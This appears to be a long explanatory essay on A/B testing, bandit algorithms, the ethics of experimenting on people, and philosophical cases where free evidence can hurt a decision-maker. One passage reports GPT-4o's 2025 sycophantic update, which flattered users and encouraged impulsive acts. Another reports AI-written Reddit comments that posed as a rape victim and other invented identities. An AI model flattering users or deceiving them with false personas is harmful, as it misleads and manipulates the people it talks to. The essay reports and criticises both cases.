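A shorter test would be better still. If the company runs the test on 1,000 users and gives the other 9,000 whichever version did better, it loses about 50 successes, and the chance that the wrong version wins is less than 1 in 1,000. But the company can't know that 1,000 users are enough unless it already knows roughly how large the difference is. If B succeeded with 50.5% of users instead of 60%, a test would need over 300,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

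Real differences between the versions in an A/B test are often small. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight tests of common design changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users each. Even these tests were too small to measure effects on revenue per user or the share of visitors who bought something. Many companies claim large gains from much smaller tests, which expose users to an unproven change and may teach the company very little.

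### How a bandit algorithm reduces the loss

A bandit algorithm keeps trying several options while shifting towards those that have done best so far. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines also has to find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others.

The usual measure of the waste is regret, which is the number of successes expected if every user had got the best option, minus the number expected from the options users actually got. In this example, each user who gets A adds 0.1 to the regret, so the even split has a regret of 500.

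Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is one of the simplest bandit algorithms. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each version, and then repeats three steps for each user:

1. Draw one possible success rate at random for each version, with likelier rates coming up more often.
2. Give the user the version with the higher draw.
3. Record whether it succeeded, and update the probabilities for that version by conditionalization.

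Suppose A has succeeded with 10 of 20 users and B with 12 of 20. For the next user, the algorithm might draw a success rate of 46% for A and 63% for B, and would then show B. For the user after that, it might draw 57% for A and 52% for B, and would show A. With few results, the possible rates are spread widely, and A often gets the higher draw. As results accumulate, the draws cluster around the true rates, and A seldom gets the higher draw if B is in fact better.

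The probability that a new user sees a given version is therefore the probability that it is the better one, given the results so far. The two groups in the table are the same size for simplicity, but in practice A would soon have fewer users than B.

| Results so far | Chance that B is better | Chance that the next user gets A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A 10 of 20, B 12 of 20 | 73% | 27% |
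| A 50 of 100, B 60 of 100 | 92% | 8% |
| A 250 of 500, B 300 of 500 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Over 10,000 users, Thompson sampling would typically lose a few dozen successes, compared with 500 for a permanent even split. Its regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of users, so ten times as many users would add only about another dozen lost successes. The even split's regret would rise to 5,000.

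### Less certainty, and an uneven burden

If the algorithm loses 30 successes, only 300 users have seen A. The company can then estimate the gap between the versions to within about 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for the even split. That is precise enough to choose B, but perhaps not to decide whether B is worth a higher running cost. The test that stops after 1,000 users is about as precise as the bandit and loses only 20 more successes. Much of the bandit's advantage over the full split therefore comes from no longer showing people a version that is clearly worse, which a well-planned A/B test can also do. The bandit is more useful when nobody knows in advance how long a test should last.

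A bandit algorithm's results are harder to interpret than those of an A/B test. A version that has bad luck early on gets few chances to recover, so its measured success rate tends to be too low. If most users of version A came on a Monday and most users of version B at the weekend, the difference between them may be due to the day. The algorithm also needs quick results, so it can respond to clicks within seconds but not to whether a student passes an exam next year.

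In an even split, every user has the same chance of getting the worse version. With a bandit algorithm, the earliest users bear most of the risk and later ones benefit. The early users can't easily complain about this, since an even split would have given them about the same chance of getting either version. If they keep using the product, they also benefit from what the company learns. But some people, such as job applicants or patients, appear only once and so miss that benefit. In the Michigan ECMO trial, which shifted its odds similarly, the only baby to get conventional care was the second of twelve.

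Small groups can also do badly. Suppose A is better for one user in ten, but B is better on average. An algorithm that uses only the average will move everyone to B. The company could run a separate bandit for the small group, but if the gap between versions is the same size in both groups, learning which is better takes a similar number of trials with 1,000 users as with 9,000. Those trials are spread over a ninth as many people, so each member of the small group gets the worse version up to about nine times as often during testing.

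### Whether people object to experiments

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to find out whether people object to tests of policies they would otherwise accept. In one study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist to prevent infections. Some read that the director puts the checklist on the back of doctors' badges, others that he puts it on posters, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. Participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35, and the test only 2.74, on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Meyer and colleagues call this pattern the A/B effect.

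The pattern appeared in eight of the nine areas studied, all except basic income. Health professionals showed it as strongly as the public. It shrank but did not disappear when the scenario was a walk-in clinic where patients already got one of two drugs depending on which doctor was free. In the four experiments where the team analysed people's explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained about consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy, although nobody in either scenario was asked for consent.

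In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) reply that these figures don't show an objection to experiments. They imagine randomly giving people a dessert with either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60%. The right comparison is therefore between the test and the policy each person likes least.

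The original studies allow a rough check of this explanation. In the retirement savings scenario, 19.4% objected to each policy and 36.8% to the test, a little less than the 38.8% expected if no one objected to both policies. The other six scenarios outside hospitals and clinics also fit the explanation or miss by a fraction of a percentage point. Because each participant had rated only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues estimated people's least-liked policies by pairing answers from different participants. By that estimate, the tests in these seven scenarios averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44.

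The reply did not cover the hospital and drug scenarios, which Dietvorst and colleagues criticize on other grounds. They object that a director who tests badges against posters could use both, but instead withholds a possibly life-saving reminder from some patients for no stated reason. *Critical condition*, an earlier paper on companies by the same three researchers, found that people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception and lacked consent.

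Heck, Chabris and colleagues then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020). In four of five scenarios, including two that the critics had preferred, people on average rated the test below the policy they themselves liked least. About 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. This answers the dessert argument, because the policies alone can't explain those people's objections. But 37% of participants ranked the test as the best of the three options.

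Later results vary widely. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, by Vogt, Heck and colleagues, reports US surveys in which between 28% and 57% of clinicians and laypeople, depending on the scenario, rated a test below the option they liked least. The aversion was weakest for tests of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody assumed that experts already knew the answer. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, who reproduced the effect only when they copied an original study exactly, and not when they changed the wording, the countries or the range of answers. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) object that the new scenarios were so long that participants may have stopped paying attention.

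Studies of people's choices have found more support for experiments. For *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 2,114 Dutch voters about six policies with uncertain effects. Majorities approved of experiments for five of the six, and support was strongest among people without a firm opinion of the policy, for whom information is worth most.

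Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, compared moral judgments with real decisions. They asked Germans how a programme to replace old refrigerators should approach low-income households. Only 39% judged a randomized test the morally best option. But when another group made choices that could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the test, as did 67% of a small group of officials and charity staff. Money may explain some of the difference, because participants could later earn rewards for predicting the results. Still, a person can have moral qualms about a test and think it worth running, so surveys about what is appropriate probably overstate the opposition a test would meet.

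### Consent and review

Even if people are inconsistent about experiments, companies may still need consent to run them. Someone who accepts an untested launch but rejects a test can become consistent by objecting to both. Meyer and colleagues themselves say it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

The best-known dispute concerns an experiment that Facebook and researchers at Cornell University published in 2014. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, they randomly changed the emotional tone of about 700,000 users' news feeds for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about 0.1% fewer positive words. The users had agreed to Facebook's general terms of service, but did not know about the experiment and could not opt out.

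Facebook's defenders can say that it was already choosing which posts people saw, with unknown effects on their moods, and that the experiment helped measure those effects. This is a good reason to study the feed. But the company gave some people a gloomier feed to see whether their mood would suffer, rather than comparing two versions that might each be good for users. The average effect was tiny, but an average over hundreds of thousands of people can hide serious harm to a few who were already depressed.

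In the United States, universities that receive federal research funding must have a board review studies on people, while companies can run their own tests without such a review. But review doesn't guarantee good judgment. In 2025, it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The university's ethics committee knew of the project. According to The Decoder, the researchers posted 1,783 comments over four months without users' knowledge. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

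Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit made formal legal demands.

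The researchers' defence depends on the value of the information, but they could have obtained some of it in other ways, such as by testing AI's persuasiveness on volunteers. To justify the deception, they would have to show that the extra information it produced was worth the harm, not just that the subject was important. They also can't justify it by arguing that untested launches are just as risky, because inventing a rape to win an argument would be wrong even if nobody recorded the results. The team later decided not to publish its findings, which further reduced what the public could gain from them.

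### When users like what is bad for them

The arithmetic of A/B tests measures benefit to users only if a "success" is good for them. A company may instead count clicks, purchases or hours spent on its site. If B succeeds more often because it makes a subscription harder to cancel, the 500 successes lost in an even split are 500 people who managed to cancel.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this can go wrong even when no one intends to exploit users. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

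Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

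A larger test of the same kind would not have helped, because if people give higher ratings to a chatbot that flatters them, more ratings only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. A bandit algorithm would have been worse, because it would have moved users to the flattering version automatically. The testers' vague unease was much harder to measure than the ratings, but it contained information they lacked.

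OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates first. Using volunteers solves the problem of consent, but they may be less vulnerable to flattery than people who rely on the chatbot for personal advice.

### Principles for company experiments

Some ethicists want companies to adopt four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medicine: respect people's autonomy, treat them fairly, avoid harming them, and do them some good. Under their proposal, fairness rules out giving users a version that clear evidence already shows to be worse. This rule is a looser form of clinical equipoise. Teams would answer 15 questions about each test, and a board of employees and outsiders would review the riskier tests. A change to a page's layout would need no special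 consent, but an experiment like Facebook's would require informed consent and compensation for participants.

It makes sense for the safeguards to depend on the risk, since asking for consent to every new button would only teach people to click "agree" without thinking. The principles are less helpful when they conflict. The Zurich team could have respected Reddit users' autonomy by telling them about the bots, but would then have learned less about how AI persuades people who don't suspect it. The proposal leaves such conflicts to case-by-case judgment. It is also voluntary, and would let the employees on a board approve a test without the outside members if they took too long.

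The proposal would also have companies screen vulnerable people out of tests, as medical researchers often do. Patients kept out of a drug trial usually don't get the drug. But a company that tests a chatbot without people in a mental health crisis will probably release it to them afterwards, without knowing how it affects them. It would be safer to study the effects on them with their consent and under close supervision, and to delay the release until the results are in.

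The proposal's safeguards also apply to tests but not to launches. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o exposed a small number of people to a sycophantic chatbot, while the launch exposed everyone who used it. If only tests need approval, a company can avoid a slow review by releasing the change to all its users without testing it. A board that reviewed every risky change, tested or not, would remove that incentive.

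## Whether free evidence can leave a decision-maker worse off

According to Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who maximizes expected value and is certain to update on the evidence by conditionalization. Such a person may still end up worse off through bad luck, but they cannot expect to be worse off before they look.

Philosophers have nevertheless described several cases in which looking at free evidence leads to a foreseeable loss. Each case drops one of the theorem's premises. In each, either the person should not look, or the theory that implies this is flawed.

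### The unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow adapt their first case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can place the hand to within one position. If it points at 53, they learn only that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

Two bets are on sale for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the number is odd and the other pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, the person should value each bet at 50 cents and buy neither. If they look and the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even. Their credence in "even" rises to 2/3, so they buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand is at 52, they buy the bet on odd and also lose. Wherever the hand points, they lose 60 cents by looking, and they know this in advance.

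Good's proof assumes that the possible results of an inquiry never overlap. In this case they do, since "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" are both true when the hand is at 52.

On Ahmed and Salow's description, the person can't tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open, so they can't avoid the loss by reasoning that they get the evidence "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53. Some people will object that we can always tell what our evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is natural to believe, but so is the claim that a glance gives only approximate information, and the two conflict. If Good's theorem holds only when we can always tell what our evidence is, it is not the platitude it appears to be.

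Another objection is that nobody can act on evidence without knowing what it is. Ahmed and Salow answer with an old example of a dog that comes to three paths, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and runs down the third. The dog acts sensibly without knowing that it has any beliefs.

Ahmed and Salow change the case to answer the objection that the person at least knows which bet they now prefer, and could buy the other one. Suppose the glance lasts slightly longer when the number is odd, long enough to reveal the exact position, but the person can't notice the difference. They will then prefer the bet on odd whatever they see, so they learn nothing from the preference. They gain 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents half the time, an average loss of 10 cents.

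The best objection is that a person who glances at 53 would probably be more confident of 53 than of its neighbours. With a credence of 0.8 in the true position and 0.1 in each neighbour, they would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but point out that the problem still arises, at a suitable price, whenever each neighbour gets a credence above 0.25. Such credences would be reasonable for someone whose past guesses were right one time in three and never off by more than one.

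Philosophers also disagree about how to measure the value of looking. Pettigrew describes a rival definition, used by Skyrms and others, that averages how good the person will think their choice is after looking. On a four-position version of the clock, with bets that gain 4 or lose 6, the person will always think their bet is worth about 0.67, so this definition counts looking as valuable even though they lose 6 every time. Pettigrew rejects the definition for this reason, and he seems right.

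Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* reports that some writers blame the theory of evidence for such losses, while Nilanjan Das gives up the claim that free evidence is always valuable. The rule for changing credences could also be at fault. Conditionalization works well when results don't overlap, but in the clock case it predictably moves people away from the truth. Ye points to Dmitri Gallow's alternative, which prevents the loss by having people conditionalize on the fact that they updated on certain evidence, not on the evidence itself. But if people always update on exactly the evidence they have, this rule also implies, implausibly, that a glance can reveal the hand's exact position.

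### When looking is itself a clue

Sometimes choosing to gather evidence is itself evidence about the fact being investigated. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a tendency to worry about one's health, so half of those who take a free test have the disease, compared with a tenth of those who don't. The disease has a value of −100 untreated and −60 treated, and treating a healthy person has a value of −20. The test is always right and doesn't affect who has the disease.

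In evidential decision theory, an act is valued by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one performs it. Taking the test then has an expected value of 0.5 × (−60) = −30, while skipping both the test and the treatment has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) = −10. On this theory, one should therefore refuse a free test that could only help, a result most people would blame on the theory rather than the test. In causal decision theory, only what an act would bring about matters. Since the test can't cause the disease, causal theorists would take it, and they regard refusing it as an irrational way of managing the news.

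Causal decision theory can go wrong too. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) simplifies a case by Patrick Maher. A psychologist, Finkelstein, has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. A volunteer can bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, winning 50 cents if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. She may look in the white box before deciding whether to bet. Finkelstein has already tried to predict whether she will look, and he left the black box's coin heads up if he expected her to look.

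Dziurosz-Serafinowicz makes the prediction 60% reliable, but to simplify the arithmetic, suppose that it is 80% reliable and that the coin in the white box reveals nothing about the other coin. The volunteer starts with a credence of 0.5 in heads, so she expects the bet to lose 25 cents. If she looks, the act of looking will raise her credence to 0.8, and she will bet. Betting is a mistake by her present credences, so under causal decision theory she should not look. But conditional on her looking, the bet has an expected value of 20 cents.

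Dziurosz-Serafinowicz therefore adds a condition called ratifiability, which forbids any act that would look worse than an alternative once the decision-maker had decided on it. He proves that, under plausible assumptions, this condition never rules out looking at free evidence. In some other problems, however, every option fails the condition, so nothing is permissible.

In *Only CDT Values Knowledge* (2024), Nielsen proves a more general result about which theories always value free evidence. As Pettigrew explains it, the theorem covers theories that value an act by supposing that one performs it, adjusting one's credences to fit, and calculating the expected value. Such a theory always values free evidence if and only if it adjusts credences by "imaging", which moves the credence in each possible situation, in fixed proportions, to the situations that would result if one performed the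 act. Theories that use imaging are a kind of causal decision theory, and evidential decision theory does not use it. The theorem doesn't conflict with the Finkelstein case, because it compares deciding with and without the evidence and does not treat the act of looking as a clue.

### Aversion to risk

Expected-value theory treats a 50% chance of 10 as equal to a certain 5. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a risk-weighted theory on which people may reasonably prefer the certain 5. It values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the weight might be the square of the probability, which makes the 50% chance of 10 worth only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

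Ye gives an example that works like a bet on a die. A safe ticket pays 2 if the die shows 1 and pays 1 if it shows 2 or 3. A bold ticket loses 1 if the die shows 1 and pays 4 if it shows 2 or 3. Both tickets pay nothing on any other roll. Before choosing a ticket, the person can find out for free whether the roll was 3 or lower.

| | Safe ticket | Bold ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value before looking | 0.67 | 1.17 |
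| Risk-weighted value before looking | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Risk-weighted value if the roll was 3 or lower | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Risk-weighted value if the roll was higher | 0 | 0 |

Before looking, the cautious person prefers the safe ticket, because the bold ticket has only a 1/3 chance of paying 4, which they weight at 1/9. If they learn that the roll was low, the chance rises to 2/3 and the weight to 4/9, so they switch to the bold ticket. If the roll was high, the tickets are equally good. Looking first therefore has the same possible payoffs as buying the bold ticket, which they value at 0.14 before looking, compared with 0.28 for the safe ticket. They should refuse the free information, and would pay a little to avoid it.

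Ahmed and Salow's second case is based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No one who maximizes expected value can have both preferences, however they value money. Together, the preferences violate the independence axiom, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in cases where both pay the same.

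Suppose a draw from 100 tickets decides these gambles, and the options in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. Someone who first learned whether the ticket was above 11 would have to make the same choice in both pairs. In at least one pair, learning this would therefore leave them willing to take the option they now reject. A bookmaker could charge such a person $1 to withhold the information.

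Peter Wakker and Ray Briggs consider this avoidance of evidence a problem for theories that reject independence, and Buchak herself considers it a serious drawback. Ahmed and Salow leave the question open. Defenders can say that such bookmakers don't exist, or that the person never had a free way to get the option they prefer, since they would have changed their mind after looking. Ahmed and Salow add that partial evidence can mislead. Expected-value theory implies that the benefits of looking at free evidence always outweigh this risk, but someone who already thinks caution is reasonable need not agree. It would therefore be circular to defend independence by assuming that free evidence is always worth having.

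### Imprecise credences

Good's theorem assumes that a person has an exact credence in every claim. Many philosophers think that people with very little evidence should have a range instead. For example, someone asked whether an unfamiliar lake is over 100 metres deep might reasonably have a credence range of 0.1 to 0.9.

Suppose this person can also bet on a fair coin that has already landed out of sight, gaining $1.50 on heads and losing $1 on tails. Their credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 25 cents. A truthful friend who knows both answers offers to say whether "the coin landed heads" and "the lake is deep" have the same truth value.

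Heads is as likely as a deep lake if the claims match, and as likely as a shallow lake if they don't. Either way, the person's credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9, an effect called dilation. The expected value of the bet then ranges from −$0.75 to $1.25, so someone who judges options by the bottom of the range will now refuse it. They know this beforehand, so by their present credences, listening to the friend costs them an expected 25 cents.

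*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise credences under the plausible existing decision rules. Bradley and Steele prefer rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to. The cautious rule in the example requires avoidance, so it is bad by that standard. A more lenient rule might permit any option that is best according to at least one credence in the range. The person could then still take the bet after hearing the friend, and the rule would not have to forbid listening.

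Others think such cases count against imprecise credences altogether. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that the only theory they knew of that never permits paying to avoid free data was standard Bayesian theory with precise and otherwise well-behaved credences. If true, this would be a strong point in that theory's favour.

### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even this theory sometimes tells people to avoid free evidence. Good's theorem requires people to be certain that they will conditionalize, and Neth thinks few people should be. People ignore base rates, see streaks in random results and occasionally suffer strokes. Someone can accept that they ought to conditionalize, plan to do it, and still doubt that they will.

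In Neth's example, Ann knows that a coin may be biased but has no idea which way. Someone will flip it twice, and she can bet on the second flip. A small bet gains or loses $1, and a large one gains $2 or loses $10. If she decides before the first flip, she expects to gain nothing. If she first sees the coin land heads, her credence that the next flip will be heads should rise to 2/3. The small bet on heads then has an expected value of about 33 cents, and the large one −$2.

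But suppose Ann might overreact and become 95% confident of another heads, in which case she would choose the large bet. (Neth's own figure is 90%, at which the two bets are equally good.) If ε is the probability that she overreacts, watching the first flip has an expected value of (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is positive only if ε is below 1/7. At 5% she can expect to gain about 22 cents by watching, and at 30% to lose about 37 cents.

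Neth also proves that for anyone with any doubt that they will update correctly, there is some possible decision in which free evidence has negative expected value. The proof assumes that their errors are not systematically related to which option is best. The result is less worrying than it sounds, because that decision may be unusual. Ann, for example, should still look at the evidence if she has a 5% chance of overreacting to it.

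This explanation fits ordinary behaviour well. Someone may skip a blood test because they know a small change within the normal range would alarm them into having more tests. A teacher may hide students' names to avoid giving an earlier grade too much weight, and an investor may choose not to check share prices every day. In these cases the person may be right not to look, and expected-value theory can explain why.

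Neth is only partly right to conclude that defenders of the theory should be slower to criticize its rivals for avoiding evidence. Ann would welcome the evidence if she trusted herself to use it properly, but the cautious buyer of the safe ticket refuses it even though they are certain they will follow their own theory perfectly. A critic can therefore accept Ann's avoidance and still object to the buyer's.

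### When other people can see that one has looked

In games and markets, gathering evidence can change how other people act. Suppose a dealer owns a sealed crate that is equally likely to hold a valuable vase or nothing. The vase is worth 100 to the dealer and 120 to a collector. If neither has looked inside, they can agree on a price of 55. The dealer gives up something worth 50 on average and the collector gets something worth 60 on average, so each expects to gain 5.

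If the collector sees the dealer look inside, the sale falls through. A dealer who has found the vase won't sell it for less than 100, and one who has found nothing will sell at any price. The collector can therefore either offer at least 100 for a crate that is worth 60 on average, or offer less and get only an empty one. The dealer loses the expected gain of 5 by looking, even if it takes no time or money.

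Looking in secret would be profitable, because the dealer could keep the vase, worth 100, or sell the empty crate for 55, for an average of 77.5. So the harm comes from the collector knowing that the dealer has looked, not from anything the dealer learns.

This case is consistent with expected-value theory, on which the dealer should leave the crate sealed. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because looking changes the outcome and so isn't free in Good's sense. But someone who counts any evidence available at no charge as free will find many exceptions to the theorem of this kind.

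### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow think that a principle they call Conditionality is a platitude close to "look before you leap". According to Conditionality, rational people will make what they do depend on the true answer to any question whenever they can do so freely. They can sometimes do this without learning the answer. Suppose someone can bet on heads or tails, and a computer can place the bet according to what the coin is made of. The bettor can tell it to bet on heads if the coin is copper and tails if it isn't, or the reverse, or to make the same bet either way.

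A person who can give instructions that depend on the answer can still choose any of their original options by giving instructions that ignore it. Being able to give instructions therefore only adds options, and the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller set it contains. This proof requires consistent preferences but not expected-value theory, so it is compatible with most risk-averse theories.

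Conditionality also explains what goes wrong in the earlier cases. A machine that could read the clock exactly would win 40 cents every time, but a glance doesn't make the person's bet depend exactly on the hand. The buyer of the safe ticket would instruct a machine to buy that ticket whatever the roll, and so would lose nothing. Ann could leave instructions to place the small bet on whichever side comes up first, and would expect to gain 33 cents however badly she might have reasoned. The dealer wouldn't benefit in this way from instructions the collector could see, because giving them would no longer be free.

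Ye objects that Conditionality is too weak because someone who acts at once can claim to have made their choice depend on a trivial question, such as whether a double-headed coin will land heads. This seems uncharitable, since Ahmed and Salow refer to any question, including informative ones. Ye objects more persuasively that Conditionality doesn't cover evidence like the glance, which doesn't exactly answer a question.

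Ye's alternative is that more informative evidence is always at least as good for people who are certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. One source is more informative than another if someone could imitate the weaker source by adding random errors to the stronger one. For example, a person can turn a forecast that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 80% of the time by reversing it at random one time in eight. Someone with the stronger forecast can therefore achieve anything they could have achieved with the weaker one.

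The principle applies even to the clock. In Ye's four-position version, suppose people correctly identify what their glance has shown them 80% of the time. On average, they lose 40 cents if they look and then follow their new credences, but gain 20 cents if they commit in advance to betting against those credences. The gain depends on their being able to do something that will look like a mistake at the time. Many decision theorists think a rational person chooses by their current preferences, whatever they planned earlier. Ye doesn't try to settle that dispute.

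### How common the exceptions are

The clock case requires evidence that regularly favours the wrong answer, which is unusual. The same glance would be very useful for a bet on whether the number is below 30. At least two of the three positions it leaves open would always be on the correct side, so the person would win 40 cents every time. The person loses in the clock case only because odd and even numbers alternate at exactly the scale at which their eyesight fails.

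Looking is itself a clue only when there is a hidden common cause or a good predictor. The losses from caution and imprecise credences may be more common, since many people have the preferences Allais described and much of what we believe is vague. But these losses arise only when the evidence leaves some of the relevant uncertainty unresolved. If the cautious buyer could have learned the exact roll, they would have bought the better ticket.

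Overreaction and being observed are the most familiar exceptions, and neither is a reason to abandon expected-value theory. Both also depend on facts that people can investigate. Ann could record how often she overreacts and compare the rate with 1 in 7, and the dealer could find out whether the collector is watching. Such facts would not settle whether a rational person may violate independence, or whether people can have evidence without knowing what it is. Those disputes depend on how plausible the principles are and what else one would have to give up to keep them.

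## Whether to judge each case or follow a rule to check

Ann might keep a record of her own errors, but that takes effort, and so does working out whether it is worthwhile. On the expected-value view, people should make that judgment for each inquiry. Many duties and professional rules instead require people to check whether or not it seems worthwhile. For example, a surgical team confirms the patient's name before every operation, even when everyone in the room is sure of it.

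### The regress of deliberation

Suppose the foreman is deciding whether to pay 1 for a sweep of his building. He has to estimate the chance that someone is inside and how bad each mistake would be, while his crew stands idle. So he should first ask whether the estimate is worth making. To answer that, he has to judge how likely the estimate is to change his mind, which also takes time. If he always had to show that thinking about a question was worthwhile before thinking about it, he could never begin.

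A defender of the expected-value view can reply that it describes which inquiries are worth making, not how to choose them. A foreman who sweeps out of habit does well if the sweep is worth the time and effort it takes, whether or not he has calculated this. This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't help him decide when to rely on habit.

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people lack the time and mental capacity to compare every option, so they stop searching when they find one that is good enough. He called this satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller can raise the price if good offers come easily and lower it if none come.

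The result depends on how much risk people accept. A foreman who accepts any risk below 1% will demolish without a sweep when his credence that someone is inside is 0.5%, and lose the 4.5 that a sweep is worth. If he insists on a risk below 1 in 1,000, he will sweep once and stop, which is the best plan on his figures. But if he tries to calculate the best level for each building, he faces the regress again.

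Someone else can do the calculation for the foreman. If he would otherwise demolish a building, a sweep that finds nine occupants in ten is worth its cost of 1 when the chance of an occupant is above about 1 in 900. A demolition firm can work this out once and give the rule to all its foremen, which spreads the effort over hundreds of jobs.

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed another answer, for programs with limited time to think. They treated each further step of computation as an act with a value of its own:

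Net value of computing = expected value of the choice made afterwards − expected value of the choice made now − cost of the time

A program can estimate this with a simple formula and statistics from earlier problems, without considering whether the estimate itself is worth making. The foreman could do something similar. If rereading the building plans has changed his decision on one job in 50, and saved 100 on average when it did, rereading them is worth about 2 per job, and he should do it if the delay costs less.

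Such estimates are only as accurate as the record they are based on, which helps least in unusual cases, where more thought may be most valuable. A program that considers one step at a time can also stop too early, just as a foreman can when considering one sweep at a time.

Each method relies on either an acceptable level or a formula that people do not re-examine each time. Nobody can judge every question on its merits, including the question of when to judge. People can still decide case by case whether to make most checks, and whether they should depends partly on how well they decide.

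### Whether people look when looking is free

Economists have tested this by offering people free information that matters only to someone else. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A always paid the chooser $6, and option B always paid $5. The partner's payment from each option depended on which of two versions of the game they were playing.

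| | Partner's payment if interests conflict | Partner's payment if interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A (chooser gets $6) | $1 | $5 |
| B (chooser gets $5) | $5 | $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) describes an experiment in which one group knew that their interests conflicted with their partners'. In that group, 74% chose B, giving up $1 of a possible $6 so that their partner would get $4 more. Another group knew only that a conflict was as likely as not, and could click a button for free to find out. In this group, 44% did not click, and 86% of those who stayed ignorant took the $6. Only 25% of those who clicked and found a conflict took it.

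Suppose a chooser values a dollar for their partner half as much as a dollar for themselves. If they don't click to find out whether their interests conflict, their best option is A, which is worth 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5. If they click, they will choose B when interests conflict (worth 7.5) and A when they align (worth 8.5), for an average of 8. Clicking is therefore worth 0.5 to them. It has some value for anyone who would choose B on learning of a conflict. Judging by the first group, that is about three-quarters of people, but only 56% clicked.

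Later experiments have given similar results. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Eight of the 22 articles they used were unpublished, according to the British Psychological Society, so journals' preference for striking results is less likely to explain the pattern. In an article for SPSP, an association of social psychologists, Vu reports that 55% chose generously when told the consequences, compared with 39% when they could avoid knowing them.

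Vu thinks some of this ignorance is wilful. People who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who had no choice about knowing. If everyone who stayed ignorant had just been distracted, the two groups should have been equally generous. But this difference could also arise because thoroughly selfish people would take the $6 whatever they learned, so they have no use for the information and need no excuse.

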